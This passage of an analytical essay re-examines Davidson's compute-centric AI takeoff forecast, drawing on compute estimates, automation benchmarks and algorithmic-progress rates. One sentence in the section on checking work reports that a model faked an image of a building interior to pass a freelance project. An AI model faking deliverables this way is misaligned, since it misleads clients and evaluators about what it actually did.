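| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5e26 | 6e26 | 3.6e28 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6e26 | 1.8e27 | 1.1e29 |
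| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 | 2e27 | 1.2e29 |

*Physical FLOP are Epoch AI's estimates. Effective FLOP are arithmetic, relative to 2020 algorithms and counted to the start of the release year.*

The table assumes that every company has the same algorithms in a given year, which is probably wrong. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that people who assessed it did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had. If so, xAI got less capability from each FLOP than Anthropic did, and one training run could reach the 20 percent point while another of equal size fell short. A claim that AI reached 20 percent "at 1e26 FLOP" is therefore not very informative without the name of the model.

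### Davidson's judgement about 1e27

Davidson considered runs of roughly this size in 2023. He thought that scaling up the best AI of the time by a factor of 300, to 1e27 effective FLOP, would not be enough for AI to readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks. GPT-3's training run was larger than GPT-2's by about the same factor. Davidson offered no measurement to support his judgment, but he used it to set an upper limit on the effective FLOP gap. If full automation needs 1e36 effective FLOP and 20 percent automation needs more than 1e27, the gap must be less than nine OOMs.

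This judgement excludes less than it seems to, because the 1e27 FLOP figure assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, Llama 3.1-405B had already passed it in 2024, and the largest runs of 2025 exceed it by a factor of 100. A 20 percent point in 2025 would then be far below Davidson's best guess of 1e32, but it would not contradict his judgement about 1e27. At his own slower rate of algorithmic progress, however, a run of 1e26 physical FLOP in 2025 is equivalent to only 4e26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so placing the 20 percent point there means he was wrong about 1e27.

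Suppose he was, and AI reached 20 percent at or below 1e27 effective FLOP. He also believed that the largest run known to him, at 3e24, had produced AI that could automate less than 1 percent of the work. The stretch from 1 to 20 percent could then span at most about two and a half OOMs. His model makes the stretch from 20 to 100 percent twice as long, or at most about five OOMs, so full automation would require at most about 1e32, four OOMs below his best guess. He couldn't keep all of his 2023 judgements, but he could avoid lowering the requirement so far by giving up the two-to-one spacing or by conceding that AI could already do more than 1 percent of the work in 2023.

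### The case for an early placement

The 20 percent point concerns what organisations could arrange within a year, so the amount of AI use neither confirms nor refutes an early date. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached close to 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure includes casual users, and it is compatible with any of the proposed dates.

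Tests of single tasks support an early date. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval consists of assignments from 44 occupations, which both AI models and experienced professionals complete. *Brief #1* from the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on AI's economic effects, reports that human raters preferred the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, in 47 percent of cases. If AI could match a professional on nearly half of the assignments in an occupation, it would be well past 20 percent there, which would support placing the point in 2025. But the assignments came with detailed specifications, and the brief stresses that the near-parity also depended on multiple attempts and on people's time for review. In an ordinary job, employers have to pay someone to write the specification and review the work.

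The most impressive evidence for an early date comes from software. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits its newest models with helping the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and with designing three working electronic devices from scratch. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and even if they are entirely true, they concern a small part of the economy. If people who write software earned 3 percent of the world's pay in 2020, automating everything they do would contribute 3 of the 20 percentage points.

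### The case against

Davidson roughly estimates that 20 percent of cognitive work is worth about $10 trillion a year. His simplified growth model implies a higher value, since automating 20 percent of all tasks in the model raises world output by at least 25 percent and at most about 95 percent.

Measured benefits are far smaller. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI's consumer surplus in the United States, the value users get minus what they pay, was $172 billion a year in early 2026. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so its share of the $10 trillion would be about $2.5 trillion, and $172 billion is 7 percent of that. At Davidson's conversion rate, that amount corresponds to between 1 and 2 percent of cognitive tasks. This is only weak evidence that the 20 percent point comes after early 2026, because the surplus figure leaves out the profits of firms that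 use AI, counts leisure as well as work, and reflects what people do with AI rather than what they could do within a year.

It is hard to blame the whole shortfall on slow adoption, as an advocate of an early date might, when several trillion dollars remain unclaimed. Some firms are quick, technically able and eager to cut costs, and they at least should have automated a fifth of their work if AI could readily do it.

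Epoch AI is such an organisation and has tried. In an early attempt, one of its senior researchers gave AI a selection of his own tasks, and the AI failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a broader test on work that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, with the models held to the standards expected of colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent of the points on the rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models, including the successors of those two, and none met the standard for an employee.

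A score of 65 percent does not mean that AI could take over 65 percent of the work. If every piece of work is only two-thirds right, an employee still has to find and fix the faulty third, which may take as long as doing the whole piece. The result therefore supports dating the 20 percent point after October 2026 for Epoch's kind of work, unless the two-thirds that AI gets right consists of separate steps that the organisation could hand over permanently.

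### Whole projects, from brief to delivery

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a direct test because it uses freelance projects that clients commissioned and paid for, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's is at least as good. The best rate was 2.5 percent when the benchmark came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the newest result, 41.3 percent, and lists the model's immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1, at 17.9 percent in the same table.

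To convert these rates into a share of all cognitive work, we have to assume how much of the world's pay goes to work that people can do remotely. Davidson also counts a plumber's decisions about where to put his hands as cognitive work, and freelance computer projects are not evidence of whether AI can make those decisions. To reach the 20 percent point, AI has to be able to take over 40 percent of remote work if that work earns half of all pay, or 60 percent if it earns a third.

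| Best model at the time | Automation rate | Share of all cognitive work if remote work earns a third of pay | Share if remote work earns half of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of the index, late 2025 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 13.8% | 20.7% |

*The shares are arithmetic. They assume that the projects represent all remote work and that AI can do none of the rest.*

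On these assumptions, AI was far below 20 percent in 2024 and 2025 and may have reached it in November 2026. The index is therefore evidence against the dates most often proposed for an early 20 percent point, but it doesn't rule out a slightly later one.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The projects lean towards visual and audio work, which is hard for current models, so AI may do better on the correspondence and paperwork that fill many office jobs. Companies could also build software around a model for a particular task, whereas the benchmark uses the same general set-up for every model and project. On the other hand, freelance projects are well defined and self-contained. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and GDPval are so much like this that even high scores would not imply end-to-end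 automation of the professions concerned.

The 41 percent success rate is also ambiguous. If AI always succeeds at 41 percent of the kinds of project, a client can hand those over without checking the results. If it succeeds 41 percent of the time at every kind, someone has to inspect each result and redo most of them. The truth is probably in between. The Center for AI Safety found that current models finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes but can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. The length of a project, by contrast, had little bearing on success.

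Checking the work also requires people. GPT-5.5's automation rate was 17.9 percent when scored by the Center's automated judge, but 6.3 percent when scored by human evaluators. In one case, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a building's interior with an image generator, and detecting this required opening the 3D model. If a client must pay a professional to check for such things, the client saves less, or nothing if the success rate is low enough. Davidson's definition requires that handing tasks to AI be profitable, so the share of tasks that AI could readily automate may be well below its success rate.

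### When AI does part of the work

People can look at the same evidence and disagree about the percentage, because much of what AI does now is somewhere between doing a task and helping with it.

Suppose a model writes 80 percent of the code that a company's engineers merge into the shared codebase, while the engineers decide what to build, divide up the work, and review the results. If writing code took 40 percent of their paid time in 2020, the model has taken over at most 32 percent of their job. The share is lower if the model mostly writes the easy parts. For example, it is 20 percent if the remaining fifth of the code would have taken half of the writing time. Some of the merged code may also be work that no one would have done without AI, such as the infeasible migrations that Anthropic describes. That code is valuable, but it doesn't replace work that people were paid for in 2020.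 If software has a 3 percent weight in the economy-wide total, even the full 32 percent adds only about one point.

AI cannot readily perform a task, in Davidson's sense, if handing it over takes too long, however well AI does it. Suppose a model settles insurance claims as accurately as experienced staff, but an insurer would need three years to replace its record systems and retrain the people who handle appeals. The task would not count. If the insurer could make these changes in ten months and simply hasn't started, the task counts in full. The two cases look the same from outside, so a forecaster needs to know what is causing the delay.

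The first insurer's case also makes it hard to tie 20 percent automation to a particular training run. If the insurer replaces its record systems for some other reason, the same model can take over claims within a year, and the automated share rises without any new training. Enough changes of this kind could push the share past 20 percent with an existing model. The effective compute needed for 20 percent automation therefore depends partly on how ready organisations are, and it may fall over time even if algorithms don't improve. Davidson's model doesn't include this effect, since it fixes the training requirement for each level of automation from the start.

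In an office of 100 clerks, each might spend eight hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI could do equally well. No clerk's job disappears, but the office has reached 20 percent by Davidson's measure, provided those hours pay as well as the others. It could produce the same output with 80 clerks, or 25 percent more with all 100.

Readers who count jobs will get a later date. A summary of Davidson's forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes the starting point as AI that can do 20 percent of all human jobs, and by that standard the office is still at 0 percent.

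It is less certain that the office could obtain the gain. If the eight hours are scattered through the week in five-minute pieces, they are harder to reassign than a single block and may go to longer breaks and more careful emails. Davidson cites 2018 research by Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning, that machine learning could fully automate few occupations, and that firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. If the redesign takes more than a year, the clerks' eight hours don't count, and studies that add up all the tasks AI can do will date the 20 percent point too early.

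### Whether there are enough chips

A shortage of chips for running the AI could also rule out an early 20 percent point. Such a shortage rarely mattered in Davidson's simulations, but he warns that if training an AI capable of full automation takes less than 1e28 FLOP, there might be too few copies of the AI to speed up research much.

Suppose the work that AI takes over pays $50 an hour. Ten trillion dollars a year then buys 200 billion hours of work. If one H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies use, can do one person's work, the world needs about 23 million of them running day and night. If one chip can do the work of ten people, it needs 2.3 million. Training Grok 4, the largest known training run, used roughly 240 million chip-hours, or about 27,000 H100s running for a year. Running AI for 20 percent of cognitive work would therefore take 80 to 800 times as much hardware, for as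 long as the AI does the work. If the work pays $10 an hour, as it might in poorer countries, both multiples are five times as high.

The companies that train frontier models would not have to supply all of this themselves. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The number of chips needed also depends on how many people's work each one can do. A chip that drafts short emails could replace dozens of people, while an agent that reasons for hours about a building plan might need several chips to itself. A shortage of hardware could therefore hold the automated share below 20 percent for a time even if the models were good enough, especially in low-paid work.

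### The AI-research point comes earlier

Evidence from AI laboratories is mainly about the share of AI research that AI could automate, which Davidson expects to rise ahead of the share for the whole economy. Coding is a large part of AI research, so a model that writes most of a laboratory's code could automate more than 20 percent of that research while adding about one percentage point to the economy-wide figure. The rest of the research, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting results, may be harder to automate. Epoch's tests included a similar task, planning research projects.

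One recalculation of Davidson's model assumes that AI systems in 2024 could automate 1 to 10 percent of AI research. If that is right, and if AI research is automated earlier than the wider economy, those systems could automate less than 10 percent of all cognitive work, and the economy-wide 20 percent point comes after 2024.

Confusing 20 percent automation of AI research with 20 percent automation of all cognitive work makes the computed date of full automation too early. Suppose AI automates 20 percent of AI research at the end of 2026 and needs one more OOM of effective compute to automate 20 percent of all cognitive work. A forecaster who counts the economy-wide gap between 20 percent and full automation from the end of 2026 will be two years early if effective compute grows at 0.5 OOMs a year, and about eleven months early if it grows at 1.08. Forecasters who change their dates because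 of what coding agents can do are relying mostly on evidence about AI research, and should add that extra time unless their gap already starts from 20 percent automation of AI research.

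## How much more compute separates 20 percent from full automation

Even if AI reaches 20 percent automation early, the date of full automation depends on how much more effective compute the remaining 80 percent of cognitive work needs. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, with a plausible range of one to eight. Among the inputs that are both very important and very uncertain, Davidson ranks this gap second, behind the compute required for full automation.

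The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the gap with a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Cognitive tasks form a landscape in which a task's area is what people earn doing it and its height is how hard it is for AI. AI capability is a rising tide. At 20 percent automation, the water covers a fifth of the land, and the gap is how much further it has to rise to cover the highest peak. Nobody has measured these heights, so Davidson estimated them from how AI systems and brains improve with size, converting each comparison into orders of magnitude (OOMs).

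### From observations to orders of magnitude

The most intuitive comparison is between GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much computation to train, and Davidson adds a factor of three for better algorithms, which makes about 2.5 OOMs of effective compute. Based on what the two models could do, he guesses that going from 20 percent of language tasks to all of them would take two more improvements of that size, or five OOMs. He lowers this to four because researchers have since found a better balance between model size and training data (the Chinchilla scaling law), so each OOM now adds more capability. He then returns to five because cognitive work includes more than language. Astral Codex Ten applies the same intuition to GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are about two OOMs apart. GPT-4 is better, but the gap between them is perhaps smaller than the gap between an AI that can do a fifth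 of all jobs and one that can do every job.

Go gives a smaller estimate. About 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's Go program by 300 to 700 points, so crossing that range takes four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude.

Differences between kinds of task are closer to what the gap is supposed to measure. Lukas Finnveden extended the trend lines of GPT models on a set of language benchmarks. With straight lines, a model scores 90 percent on the easiest benchmark about four OOMs of compute before it does so on the hardest, and with S-shaped curves about five. Davidson leaves out a text-completion benchmark that closely resembles the models' training task, which brings the estimate to four, and subtracts another OOM for the Chinchilla improvement. He then adds two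 OOMs as a guess, which brings the estimate back to five, because people had picked the benchmarks to challenge the language models of the time, while paid work varies much more.

Automating some work may also require a more compute-intensive kind of training. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system, is about as large as GPT-1, but it learned by playing and took roughly 2e23 FLOP to train, compared with 1e19 for GPT-1. If AI can do some jobs only after training like AlphaStar's, the gap could exceed four OOMs for that reason alone.

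Cotra's biological anchors report calls a related idea horizon length, meaning how much data a model has to process before its developers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. They can tell immediately if the model predicts the next word, but it might take months if the model runs a business. If a horizon of ten seconds is enough for the first 20 percent of tasks and the hardest tasks need one of a month, which is about 260,000 times as long, the gap is over five OOMs. Davidson gives this little weight unless full automation needs a very large amount of compute, because he doubts that horizon length is a useful concept.

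Evidence from brain size suggests a much narrower gap. Davidson infers from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10 percent larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases make a brain ten times as large and add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He supposes that an equivalent gain would take an AI from performing less than 20 percent of tasks to performing nearly all of them. A model ten times as large also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times as much compute, or two OOMs. If the larger model needs no extra data, and a gain equivalent to going from an IQ of 70 to 125 is enough, the gap shrinks to half an OOM.

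Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic. It treats ability as a single scale, but a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and a person with an IQ of 45 can't. Comparisons with animals have the same weakness, and they also depend on which animal could do a fifth of human work if evolution had selected it for that. The gap is one or two orders of magnitude if that animal is a chimpanzee, and four to six if it is a rat.

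Another reason to expect a narrow gap is that it is hard to automate part of a job. Someone who gives a presentation has to research the topic, plan the talk, write it, check it and deliver it. An AI that can write the talk only from a specially formatted plan saves little time, because a person has to prepare the plan. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a toy example in which each job consists of 90 out of 100 basic tasks, and AI is of no use in a job until it can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the basic tasks in random order, it is useless in most jobs until it has learned about 89 of the 100. After learning the other 11, it can do every job completely.

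The full-automation requirement also limits the gap, which can't be wider than the distance between the requirement and a training run that falls short of 20 percent. From 3e24 FLOP, the largest run when Davidson wrote, to his 1e36 is 11.5 OOMs. (His summary says 7.5, apparently by mistake, since the full report says 12.)

| Evidence | Davidson's estimate of the gap (OOMs) | Weight, from 1 to 5 |
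|---|---|---|
| Full-automation requirement | Upper bound | 5 |
| Differences between kinds of task | Over 3, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 |
| Difficulty of partly automating a job | Smaller | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | Over 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | Best guess 2 to 3, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Limits of existing AI | Tightens the upper bound | 3 |
| Animal brain size | Best guess 3, 1 plausible | 2 |
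| Horizon length | Over 5 | 2 |

*Estimates and weights from the* Takeoff speeds report.

With these weights, the five numerical estimates average 4.2 OOMs, close to Davidson's best guess. The average is about four mostly because it falls between the estimates based on AI systems, which are about five, and those based on brains, which are two or three.

### Objections to the estimate

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* rates the problems with this evidence as severe. The reviewer thinks improvement within one domain is the wrong measure, since AI has already gone from beginner to champion in some domains while barely starting in others. The range of skill in Go also reflects practice and motivation, and only the very best players can make a living from the game.

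The reviewer also objects that Davidson averages lower bounds. If brain comparisons imply a gap of at least two OOMs and differences between tasks imply at least four, then the gap is at least four, and averaging the two gives too low a figure. The reviewer would keep the IQ comparison only as a loose lower bound, and would make it even looser because there is no evidence that people with larger brains learn from more data.

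The complaint about averaging changes the estimate more. Dropping the within-domain evidence lowers the weighted average from 4.2 to 4.0 OOMs, and dropping the brain comparisons too raises it to 5. The reviewer adds that the sources of difficulty could add up. If tasks that need AlphaStar-style training vary as much in difficulty as language tasks do, and also need four OOMs more compute, the hardest of them could need over eight OOMs more compute than the easiest language task.

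The reviewer's eight OOMs are not directly comparable with Davidson's figure, because the reviewer measures from the easiest task to the hardest, while Davidson starts counting after the easiest fifth. Davidson's rule is that the stretch from about 1 to 20 percent is half as long as the rest, so eight OOMs in total leave about 5.3 for the gap between 20 percent and full automation. Taking the largest lower bound also makes the estimate depend on the most doubtful argument. Horizon length would set the minimum at five OOMs, although Davidson is not sure that the concept is useful. The reviewer's case makes five OOMs a more natural central guess than four, but it doesn't justify a central guess of eight.

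The objection to within-domain evidence also applies to newer results. In the Remote Labor Index, the share of freelance projects that AI completes acceptably rose from 2.5 percent in late 2025 to 41.3 percent about a year later. If the share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve at that pace, it goes from 20 to 95 percent in about 1.3 years. At the growth rates used earlier, effective compute would grow by 0.7 to 1.4 OOMs in that time, which would be a very narrow gap. But freelance computer projects are only one kind of work, and developers may have made much of the progress by teaching models to use tools better, which does not require a larger training run. The result is good evidence that AI can get through similar kinds of work quickly once it starts, but weak evidence about other kinds of work.

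Full automation may also need something that more compute can't supply. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* argues that 2020-style models can't apply abstract principles to new situations reliably enough for safety-critical jobs, however much compute goes into them. It also argues that lawsuits, unions and professional bodies could keep developers from getting training data, most importantly in health care. If either is true, the gap for those tasks can't be measured in OOMs of compute, and when it closes depends on when someone finds a new method or obtains the data.

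Later evidence counts against the claim about abstraction. The review found no empirical evidence that language models could generalise at all, which is hard to reconcile with models that complete two-fifths of a varied set of commissioned projects. The argument about data is stronger, because a model can't learn from medical records that its developers aren't allowed to use.

### When AI takes the easy tasks first

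If AI reached 20 percent automation early only because the first fifth of the work suits it unusually well, full automation requires much more compute than 20 percent did and may be no nearer.

The best precedent for this comes from Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, which estimates that people may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700. Most people then worked in agriculture, and farm machines took over many of the small judgements involved in physical work. These methods came nowhere near automating everything. If someone in 1900 had seen that machines had taken over a fifth of the work of 1700, and expected a few more orders of magnitude of engine power to automate the rest, they would have been badly wrong.

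The *Takeoff speeds report* discusses this history in reply to a different objection, that past automation caused no economic explosion and so AI won't either. Automating 90 percent of tasks could make people more than ten times as rich. That is growth of roughly 1 percent a year if it takes 300 years, and more than 20 percent a year if it takes ten. The difference in speed explains why earlier automation caused no explosion, but the reply depends on AI automating tasks quickly, and a wide compute gap between 20 percent and full automation would prevent that.

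AI has an advantage over people at tasks that resemble its training, come with plenty of examples, reward memory or tireless attention, and have answers that are easy to check. It also helps if mistakes do little harm. Which tasks make up the first 20 percent therefore matters as much as when AI reached it. If almost all of them are of this kind, we still don't know how much harder the remaining tasks are. If they include long projects whose results are hard to judge, the remaining tasks are probably closer to being automated. The Center for AI Safety's tests gave mixed evidence on this, because success depended much more on the kind of project than on its length.

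The analogy with 1700 is imperfect because language models improve at many tasks together when developers train them on more data with more compute, whereas improving a threshing machine did nothing for bookkeeping. Language models' success at the first fifth is therefore stronger evidence about the rest than a threshing machine's was. How much stronger depends on whether the rest is similar enough for the same training to help.

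Reaching 20 percent automation in the mid-2020s also tests Davidson's argument that AI is of little use in a job until it can do nearly all of it. If he is right, full automation should be close once AI reaches 20 percent. Each year after 2025 without full automation therefore makes it more likely that partial automation was easier than he thought, which would remove one of his reasons for expecting a narrow gap.

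However, a slow move from 20 percent to full automation could make some of the hardest remaining tasks easier to automate, because firms that automate one task often make neighbouring tasks easier for AI. Davidson thinks that adding this effect to his model would make both very fast and very slow transitions less likely.

His main reply to the easy-tasks argument is that the compute required for full automation limits how wide the gap can be. If full automation requires only 1e30 effective FLOP and a 2025 run was worth 4e26, at most 3.4 OOMs remain, however well the first tasks suited AI. There are good reasons to believe the requirement is low. The reviewer wouldn't be surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1 percent as many connections, which would put them within one OOM of the AI systems of the time. But someone who thinks AI has automated only the easy tasks has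 no reason to accept a low requirement. The reply shows that a low requirement is incompatible with a wide gap, but not which of the two to reject.

### What the 2023 filter removed

Davidson built this limit into his Monte Carlo simulation by redrawing any inputs that had the AI of the time automating more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research and development. In his model, AI reaches about 1 percent of tasks one and a half gaps below the full-automation requirement. The first condition requires that level to be higher than the largest training run of 2022, which was worth about 5e24 effective FLOP if algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years.

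| Full-automation requirement (effective FLOP) | Widest gap that passes the 1 percent condition (OOMs) |
|---|---|
| 1e28 | 2.2 |
| 1e30 | 3.5 |
| 1e31 | 4.2 |
| 1e36 | 7.5 |

*Arithmetic from Davidson's spacing of tasks. The condition on AI research removes further draws when research is much easier to automate than other work.*

At a requirement of 1e36, this condition removes almost none of Davidson's range, because he rarely considered gaps wider than eight OOMs. At 1e30, it removes more than half. As a result, the condition cut the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

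Davidson did not redraw the requirement because the biological anchors distribution already reflected how far AI was from transforming the economy, and adjusting the requirement again would have counted that evidence twice. The correction therefore had to be made to the gap. The filter narrowed the gap only because AI seemed to be doing so little in 2023, so an estimate of 3.3 OOMs doesn't necessarily apply to a world in which AI reached 20 percent automation two years later.

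### Conditioning on 20 percent in 2025

Repeating Davidson's procedure with the new fact would widen the estimated gap, because it would rule out narrow gaps paired with high requirements. If a forecaster keeps the requirement at 1e36, only the gaps of 7.6 or 9.4 OOMs worked out earlier remain possible, depending on how fast algorithms improve. In 2023 the procedure narrowed the estimate by ruling out wide gaps paired with low requirements.

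Holding the compute requirement for full automation fixed is also harder to defend if 20 percent automation arrives this early, because the early date is evidence about that requirement as well as about the gap between 20 percent and full automation. Both estimates should be allowed to change.

Suppose a forecaster starts by treating three possible requirements, 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36, as equally likely. Davidson's best guesses for the corresponding gaps are about 2.5, 3 and 4 OOMs, and the forecaster's uncertainty about each gap is a normal distribution centered on his guess, with a standard deviation of two OOMs. The forecaster then learns that the 20 percent point was a run of 1e26 physical FLOP in 2025.

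| Requirement (effective FLOP) | Gap this implies, slow algorithmic progress | New probability | Gap this implies, fast algorithmic progress | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 3.4 | 78% | 1.6 | 50% |
| 1e33 | 6.4 | 20% | 4.6 | 40% |
| 1e36 | 9.4 | 2% | 7.6 | 11% |

*Arithmetic. Slow progress means that algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, fast progress that they improve threefold a year. Percentages are rounded.*

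The high requirement becomes unlikely, so in this example an early 20 percent point is good evidence that full automation needs less compute than Davidson thought. But the average gap between 20 percent and full automation grows from 3.2 OOMs to 4.1 with slow algorithmic progress, or to 3.4 with fast progress. Davidson's central guesses alone suggest a gap of only two or three OOMs for such an early point. Allowing for the uncertainty around them brings the estimate back to three or four, because AI could also reach 20 percent early if the gap is unexpectedly wide.

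People may disagree about what an early 20 percent point implies because they were unsure of different things beforehand. If the standard deviation for the gap is four OOMs instead of two, the average gap rises to about five and a half OOMs with slow algorithmic progress and a little over four with fast progress. The less a forecaster knew about the gap, the more an early 20 percent point raises their estimate of it, and the less it brings forward their expected date for full automation.

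Davidson's judgement that AI was still below 1 percent in 2023, combined with his two-to-one spacing of tasks, limits the gap further, to at most 3.8 OOMs if algorithmic progress is slow or 5.9 if it is fast. A sceptic who defends a gap of eight has to reject that spacing and argue that the tasks best suited to AI need similar amounts of compute, while the rest are spread over a wide range. Past farm machinery is a precedent for this pattern, but nobody has shown that today's cognitive work follows it.

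## How fast effective compute grows

The dates computed so far assume that effective compute grows by 0.5 or 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. The slower rate is Davidson's 2023 forecast for crossing a four-OOM gap without help from AI, and the faster one comes from later measurements. Effective compute seems to have grown faster than he expected, mainly because algorithms improved faster. Researchers find algorithmic progress the hardest part of this growth to measure.

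### The 2023 forecast and later measurements

Davidson forecast spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency separately for the years after wake-up. He guessed that the world's total spending on FLOP would grow at 22 percent a year, based on semiconductor revenues, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how fast countries expanded wartime munitions production. Developers would add about 75 percent a year by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one run, until that share hit its ceiling. The largest training runs had already grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the *Takeoff speeds report* attributes about 150 percent a year of that growth to the rising share.

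He modeled progress in hardware and algorithms as depending on cumulative research spending. Each doubling of that spending has recently led to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, but only about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. He expected cumulative spending on software research to grow 25 percent a year, which implies that algorithmic efficiency grows 31 percent a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the later measurements. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year.

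| Source of growth | Davidson, while the chip share rises | Davidson, afterwards | Later measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 0.42 | 0.10 | – |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Physical compute (the two rows above) | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.60–0.70 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 0.66 | 0.33 | 1.08–1.18 |

*OOMs a year, converted by arithmetic from the yearly rates. Davidson rounds his totals to 0.7 and 0.4, and he expects FLOP per dollar to speed up gradually.*

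Physical compute grew only a little faster than Davidson forecast for the years after wake-up. Algorithms account for two-thirds to four-fifths of the difference between the two total rates, so whether 1.08 is a better rate than 0.5 depends mostly on whether algorithms improve threefold a year.

The figure for physical compute may also be out of date, because developers have disclosed little since 2024. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in mid-2025, the largest known training run grew nearly fourfold a year. But Grok 4 was still the largest known run in July 2026, which lowers the average since GPT-4 to about 2.6-fold, or 0.4 OOMs, a year. Either growth has slowed or a company has trained a larger model without disclosing it.

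### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Researchers don't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually measure how much more capable models have become, subtract what the growth in training compute would explain, and credit the rest to algorithms. That remainder therefore also includes the effect of better training data and any error in the compute figures.

A forecaster who takes the growth of physical compute from one study and algorithmic progress from another may count some of the progress twice. Suppose models improve in a year as much as a twelvefold increase in effective compute would predict. If developers used four times as much physical compute, algorithms improved threefold, but if they used only twice as much, algorithms improved sixfold. Combining the fourfold figure with the sixfold one would give 24-fold growth instead of twelvefold. Multiplying 4.5-fold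 growth in physical compute by the highest estimate of algorithmic progress below gives 1.65 OOMs a year, which may be too high for this reason.

| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's assumption for full automation | 1.3x | 0.12 |
| Pretraining of language models, small scale | 1.5x | 0.18 |
| Matching AlexNet, an image classifier, 2012–2020 | 1.7x | 0.23 |
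| Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5x | 0.40 |
| Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.55x | 0.41 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3x | 0.48 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5x | 0.54 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10x | 1.00 |

*The first and third rows come from Davidson's work and the others from the review by Cunningham and colleagues. Conversions are arithmetic.*

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. Some cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. These leave out all later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for successful answers. Much of the recent progress came from these later stages, so estimates that include them are higher.

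Davidson had some reason to choose a low figure. Algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years in most areas where this was measured, but researchers measure progress on the benchmarks they are trying to beat, and a technique that helps with one benchmark may help little with running a company. He estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

It also matters whether a study measures progress at the frontier or the decline in compute that other developers need to catch up. A developer matching an existing model can copy its methods or train on its outputs, and so may need far less compute than the first developer did. Full automation lies beyond the frontier, where there is no model to copy, so a high rate of catch-up progress is a poor guide to how fast developers will get from 20 percent to full automation.

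The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. This supports the reviewer of Davidson's work who objected to using a single exchange rate between physical and effective FLOP. It also means algorithmic progress may slow when training runs stop growing.

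### What could slow the growth

Cost is the limit whose timing is easiest to estimate. If physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as many FLOP as the year before, spending on the largest run has to grow about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would rise from $490 million for Grok 4 in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030 and $1 trillion, or roughly 1 percent of world output, in 2031. Davidson caps spending at about that level.

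A developer also has to pay for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At that ratio, a developer's total research bill would reach $1 trillion about two years before the cost of its largest run did. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, nearly as fast as these costs, but the companies still depend largely on outside investors, who could lose confidence before spending reaches that level.

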